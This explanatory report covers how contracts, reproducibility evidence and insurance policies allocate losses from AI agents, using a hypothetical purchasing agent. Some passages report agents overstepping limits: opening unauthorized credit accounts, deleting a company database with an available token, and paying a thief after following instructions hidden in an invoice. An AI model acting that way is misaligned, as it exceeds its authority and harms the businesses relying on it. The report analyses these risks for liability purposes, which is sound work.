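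### What an expert can establish

An expert with complete records can establish, without reproducing the behavior, which commands the agent issued, which model responded, whether the precautions were on and whether the action departed from the baseline.

Repeating the agent's original run may be impossible. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) explains that an agent can reach the same decision through a different series of steps, and that a test on live data that has changed doesn't measure the same thing as a test on saved data. An earlier paper on the same recorder, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), distinguishes running a live model again from using its stored responses to reconstruct the original run. The reconstruction helps establish what happened, while a new run is evidence of what the agent tends to do.

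New runs can still help identify a cause. Suppose the retailer's price list contained errors, and the expert simulates 200 shortages with that list and 200 with a corrected one. If the agent opens credit accounts in 60 of the first set and two of the second, the errors probably contributed. If it opens none in either set, the true rate is probably below 1.5 percent in both, but the retailer still has a claim because the log shows that the agent did open the accounts.

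The expert usually cannot establish why the model borrowed that day, or exactly what it would have done if one instruction had been different. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the expert may not even be able to run the simulations. So the contract should not require the retailer to reproduce or explain the behavior. If the vendor blames the price list, it should have to prove that the list contributed.

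### Passing the claim to the model developer

A vendor that has paid the retailer $1.75 million may want to recover some of it from the model developer, but the developer's standard terms are unlikely to help. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of nine AI providers and found that the terms consistently left users responsible for correctness and compliance, although indemnities and liability caps varied. The vendor is a customer of the model developer, so it needs to negotiate a right to recover from the developer before it promises bands to the retailer.

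The model developer should not have to pay for everything its model does inside someone else's product. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that depend on a particular agent's tools and surroundings. But it adds that some risks are easier to deal with in the model itself, and that companies building agents depend on the provider's assurances. A reasonable division would make the developer pay for failures caused by a model update, and the vendor pay for failures caused by its own tools and instructions. The vendor could test whether an update caused a failure by running the same simulated shortages on the old and new versions, if both are still available. The vendor also needs the developer to announce updates, because customers may ask the vendor for notice of material changes to the model, according to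 Morgan Lewis.

The vendor might prefer a clause like Bauer's, under which the subcontractor received its share only after the main contractor had collected the money. This would protect a small vendor from paying a large claim out of its own funds. But the retailer would have to wait for the outcome of a claim it did not control, and would get nothing if the model developer refused to pay or became insolvent. A retailer that has paid extra for the bands should insist that the vendor pay first. If the vendor cannot afford that, the two could agree that the vendor pays the first $0.5 million immediately and the rest when it recovers the money from the model developer.

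The developer's cap may be high enough for one claim but too low for a faulty update that affects many customers. Suppose the vendor pays the developer $10 million a year and the cap is one year's fees. That could cover the retailer's $1.75 million loss. But if all 100 customers had the same loss, the vendor would owe $175 million, and the cap would cover less than 6 percent of it.

The deadlines in the two contracts also have to fit together. If the vendor must notify the developer within five days of the event, it may miss the deadline before the retailer has reported the problem. The five days should start when the vendor receives the retailer's notice. Ideally, the same expert should decide both claims. Otherwise, one expert could find that the model misbehaved and make the vendor pay the retailer, while another could find that the vendor's tools were at fault and reject its claim against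 the developer.

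## Insuring the risk

Under the bands, the vendor of the purchasing agent owes the retailer $1.75 million. A young software company may not have the money, so the retailer will want the vendor to be insured. Even the largest developers cannot count on insurance to cover all their losses. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers are able to cover, as Sellers reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Its insurance also did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025, though Semafor noted that the reported figures conflicted.

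### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers prefer risks whose odds they can estimate, whose losses they can define, and that do not hit every policyholder at once. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine such criteria. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an insurance research group applied them to generative AI in 2025. Only one of the nine raised no concern. Generative AI clearly failed on the maximum possible loss and on information asymmetry, since a customer knows far more about its own use of AI than the insurer can find out.

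The odds of a loss are hard to estimate because insurers have seen few claims. CSIS adds that false AI output has cost companies anywhere from less than C$1,000 (Air Canada) to $1.5 billion (Anthropic). That range exaggerates how hard it is to predict the size of a loss, because Anthropic's settlement was about copyright, not a model's mistakes. Losses from one kind of agent doing one kind of work should vary much less, especially if a spending limit caps them.

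Insurers can't get the odds from surveys either. RSA, which sells identity security, paid for a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders at organizations with at least 2,500 employees. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 40.7 percent said an AI agent had led to a security incident. The survey did not define "AI agent" or "security incident", and RSA's chief executive, Greg Nelson, accepts that some respondents may have counted a misused chatbot. Respondents also said only whether an incident had ever happened, but an insurer needs a yearly rate. At a constant risk, 40.7 percent would mean about 23 percent a year if all these organizations had used agents for two years, and about 12 percent if they had used them for four.

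The survey is more useful as a warning that insurers cannot set prices by asking customers in a questionnaire how safe they feel. Among leaders who were extremely confident that they could find every agent in their organization, 49 percent reported an incident, compared with 17 percent of the least confident. The confident leaders may notice more incidents, or they may have invested in controls after having one.

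A contract with a good baseline would give the insurer better information and help define the loss. If an agent buys 10,000 umbrellas and the summer is dry, the retailer has made a bad purchase, which no insurer wants to cover. But if the baseline says the agent may not open credit accounts and it opens 40, the agent has clearly exceeded its authority.

### One fault shared by 1,000 customers

Suppose 1,000 retailers each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million because of a faulty agent. An insurer that covers them all should expect to pay $10 million a year, or $10,000 per retailer.

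If the faults are separate, the insurer will receive about ten claims a year, and more than 20 in only about 0.15 percent of years, so $20 million will nearly always cover them. If all the retailers depend on one model and a single fault in it causes all the losses, there is a 99 percent chance each year of no claims and a 1 percent chance of 1,000 claims totaling $1 billion. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs to keep $1 billion available.

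The table shows what this does to the price. It assumes that the insurer collects the expected $10 million in premiums, has to hold the rest as capital, and pays investors 8 percent a year for that capital. (The figures are invented and leave out the insurer's running costs.)

| Source of the losses | Money the insurer needs | Yearly price per retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate faults | $20 million | $10,800 |
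| Faults in four models, each used by 250 retailers | $250 million | $29,200 |
| A fault in one model used by all | $1 billion | $89,200 |

Few retailers would pay $89,200 a year to insure against an average loss of $10,000. The middle row is more promising. If the four models fail independently, the chance that two fail in the same year is about 1 in 1,700, so an insurer can charge much less by limiting how many of its policyholders depend on one model. To do that, it has to know which model each agent uses, and customers often don't know that themselves.

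Insurers already worry that one AI failure could lead to many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's mistake (Salangsang 2026, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*). CSIS compares the problem to terrorism and nuclear accidents, for which governments have agreed to pay part of the largest losses, and wants the US Congress to prepare a similar arrangement for AI. Until that happens, a company should assume that its policy will pay least in a year when many companies' agents fail at once.

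### Policies that companies already have

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or harms them through advertising. The retailer's $3.0 million loss is purely financial, so this policy would not pay for it. It probably would not have paid for PocketOS's database either, because standard US policy forms do not treat electronic data as tangible property.

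Professional liability insurance pays when customers claim that faulty work caused them a loss. Technology companies buy a version called technology errors and omissions, or tech E&O. The law firm Fenwick notes that these policies could cover AI-related software errors even before insurers mentioned AI. Tech E&O is the policy most likely to help in the purchasing-agent example, but the vendor holds it, and it normally pays only if the vendor is legally liable.

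Cyber insurance covers a company's own costs as well as claims by others. Most policies require a security event, such as an intruder getting in. The PocketOS agent used a working token and nobody attacked anything, so Salangsang thinks the policy may not have been triggered. PocketOS could reply that nobody had authorized the agent to use that token. Many cyber policies also cover system failure, meaning an outage without an attack, and PocketOS might have a stronger claim under that part. The retailer could use neither argument, because all its systems worked and its agent bought too much.

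Crime insurance covers stolen money, and CSIS reports that most companies don't have it. Some cyber insurers now say they will treat a payment prompted by a deepfake, a faked voice or video, as fraud. Coverage is less certain for the $60,000 that the retailer's agent paid to a thief after reading hidden text in an invoice, because a clause about deceiving an employee may not apply to deceiving software.

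| Policy | PocketOS deletion | Purchasing agent's $3.0 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Probably not | No |
| The vendor's tech E&O | Only if the vendor is liable | Only if the vendor is liable |
| The deployer's cyber policy | Perhaps, as system failure | Unlikely |
| The deployer's crime policy | No | No |

An insurance industry table that CSIS reproduces overstates how far insurers have retreated. It compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but many of those policies never covered that kind of loss, whether a person or an AI caused it. The same loss can also sometimes fall under more than one policy. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, suggests that either cyber or property insurance might cover the lost business if an AI failure at a logistics platform disrupts a supply chain.

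### The exclusions of 2026

Many policies written before generative AI neither include nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. More than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote that report with staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations, according to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (2026). AIUC sells insurance for agents, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. Even so, a customer with silent cover may be better protected today than after its next renewal.

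Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard wording for US insurers, has given them three optional exclusions for general liability policies, with an edition date of January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes Verisk's descriptions of them:

- CG 40 47, the broadest, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
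- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

CG 35 08, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The definition does not mention actions, but the language model inside an agent clearly meets it. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI was only one of several causes.

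It is hard to tell how many customers these exclusions affect. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports 4,078 state filing records by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Each record shows that an insurer can use an exclusion in one state, so a single insurer may account for dozens of records, and some insurers may never use the exclusion. AIG, for example, has filed for one but has stated that it has no current plans to use it, according to CSIS. Verisk planned to add similar options for small-business and farm policies in 2026, according to its *2025 Year in Review*.

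The exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is more dangerous for agent vendors. It applies to E&O policies and to policies that protect directors and trustees, and CSIS quotes it as barring claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An E&O policy with that exclusion would be almost useless to a vendor that sells only AI agents.

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, defends exclusions by arguing that insurers who cannot exclude a risk they don't understand may refuse to insure the customer at all. That is plausible, and a customer who sees an exclusion at least knows to look for cover elsewhere. But Rosanes reports that contractors cannot yet buy a standalone replacement from insurers regulated in the usual way, whereas companies that lost cyber cover under general liability policies could buy separate cyber insurance. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal,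 expects some insurers to cover AI for an extra premium rather than exclude it, and points out that there has been no leading court case on how to read the exclusions.

### How cyber insurers are changing their policies

Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify what they cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, found that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording:

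- QBE continues to cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. It calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk".
- Beazley says customers want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it is developing new cover. CSIS reports that its underwriters also ask customers detailed questions about how they manage AI.
- MSIG's head of cyber for North America, Ryan Kratz, expects insurers to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to find weaknesses and attack by itself.

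QBE's position helps a company whose agent lets a hacker in, but not one whose agent causes the damage on its own. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that cases are harder when there is no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorized use of a password.

Some insurers are also discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many organizations. Another would apply when an agent "acting as designed" makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. The second would be particularly bad for the retailer. Nobody had forbidden its agent to open accounts and no component had failed, so an insurer could argue that the agent was keeping the shelves full, as it was designed to do.

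Even a policy that expressly covers AI may pay much less for AI claims than its headline limit. Salangsang gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that covers only $500,000 in AI claims.

In October the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars after several agents had escaped their developers' control, according to a summary on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026). Insurers and their lawyers were studying whether the insurers would have to pay if such incidents led to lawsuits. They were also concerned that executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could face claims over their models' behavior, which directors' and officers' insurance might cover. Insurers were still only anticipating these claims, and Reuters had noted in August that the incidents disclosed by then had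 caused no reported damage. Directors' and officers' insurance would do little for a customer like the retailer, whose claim is against the vendor, not its managers.

### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Claims Journal lists model underperformance, false output and intellectual property infringement among the risks covered by Armilla, AXA XL and Munich Re's aiSure. Their approaches differ:

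| Insurer | What it covers | Testing or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI product performing worse than agreed, such as a mortgage-screening tool | Munich Re evaluates the product first |
| Armilla | Claims against a company whose AI performs below expectations | Armilla assesses the model |
| AXA XL | Certain generative AI risks, as an addition to a cyber policy | The cyber policy's own terms also apply |
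| AIUC | For the voice company ElevenLabs, financial loss from false output, and data leaks | The agent must meet a standard with about 50 requirements |

The AIUC entry relies on TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive. AIUC wrote the certification standard itself, and existing insurers back its policies. If those insurers lose money on certified agents, they have a reason to demand a stricter standard. But the market is too young to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

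CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is more than enough to cover the retailer's loss, but not the $175 million the vendor would owe if 100 customers had the same loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and catastrophe models.

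A policy that pays for measured underperformance may pay nothing for an unforeseen loss. Suppose an insurer pays if the purchasing agent makes more than 100 mistakes in its 500,000 tasks. In the year of the shortage, the agent makes its usual 20 mistakes and opens 40 credit accounts. Even if each account counts as a mistake, the total is only 60, so the insurer pays nothing toward a $3.0 million loss. Such a policy protects against an agent gradually getting worse at its job, but not against an otherwise reliable agent doing something nobody thought to measure.

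A policy that covers false output has a different gap, because the retailer's agent may not have produced any. It correctly detected that stock was short. Broad liability insurance that expressly includes AI would fit the retailer's case better, because it covers the vendor's liability without requiring anyone to predict the mistake. The specialist insurer CFC added AI wording to seven types of policy in June 2026, according to CSIS. But such a policy still pays only if the vendor is liable, which standard software terms make difficult to prove.

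In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) expects companies to combine several policies instead of buying one that covers everything an agent might do. Insurers would base the price largely on which systems an agent can change and who approves its actions, because the same model is far more dangerous in a payment system than in a drafting tool. They would also agree in advance how to divide losses with more than one cause. That would help if an agent followed instructions hidden in an invoice, since a cyber insurer could blame the agent's design and an errors and omissions insurer could blame the attacker.

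### Fitting the contract to the policy

Contracts often require a vendor to carry insurance, but requiring only "$5 million of professional liability insurance" is not enough for an agent, because the policy may exclude AI claims or cover them up to a lower limit. The retailer should ask about both and read the relevant pages of the policy, since the usual one-page certificate may not mention either. Most professional liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the vendor should also be required to stay insured for a year or two after the contract ends.

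A vendor's customers usually share one policy limit. A vendor with a $10 million policy can truthfully show each of its 100 customers a certificate for $10 million. If they all have the same loss, the policy provides $100,000 each.

The biggest gap appears when a company promises more in a contract than its insurer has agreed to cover. Under the sample trigger, the vendor pays for an unforeseeable action even if the vendor was not negligent. Many liability policies exclude liability that a company has only because of a contract, so the vendor's insurer could refuse to cover the very protection that makes the clause valuable to the retailer. If the insurer accepts the clause but limits AI claims to $500,000, the vendor must still pay $1.25 million of the $1.75 million itself.

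The vendor should show its insurer the clause before signing and ask for written confirmation that the policy covers it. If the insurer refuses, the parties know that the vendor would have to pay from its own money, and they can reduce the promise to an amount it could afford. They should also use the same definitions in the contract and the policy where they can. If the policy covers an "AI error" and the contract covers an "unforeseeable action", the retailer may win its claim against the vendor, and the vendor may then lose its own claim against the insurer.

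AI exclusions can also put a company in breach of its contracts. Gallagher warns construction companies that CG 40 47 may leave them without insurance that their customers require. An agent vendor whose contract requires general liability cover without AI exclusions could be in breach from the day its insurer adds one.

The retailer may want to insure the $1.25 million it bears under the bands. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. The insurer gets no better rights than the retailer had, but unless the contract rules out negligence claims, it might still sue the vendor for the share the retailer agreed to bear. A waiver of recourse prevents this. The retailer should check its policy before signing one, because some insurers require consent and many accept a waiver only if the customer signed it before the loss. The waiver should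 cover only the retailer's own share, so the vendor still has a reason to test its agent.

An insurer's claims procedure can also conflict with the contract. Many liability policies forbid a customer to admit liability or pay a claim without the insurer's consent, so a vendor that promptly pays the retailer, as the contract requires, could lose its cover. The contract should therefore let the insurer take part in the expert's decision, and the insurer should agree beforehand to accept the result. The expert and the insurer could use some of the same evidence. Nelson advises insurers to ask for activity logs, records of who approved high-impact actions, and proof of how quickly a company can cut off an agent's access. In RSA's survey, only 21.4 percent of organizations could fully cut off access in less than an hour.

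Insurance policies usually last a year, while the contract may run for three. If the vendor's insurer adds an AI exclusion at the first renewal, the vendor's promise continues without insurance to back it. The contract should require the vendor to report any such change before it takes effect. The retailer could then lower the agent's spending limit, buy its own cover at the vendor's expense, or end the contract.
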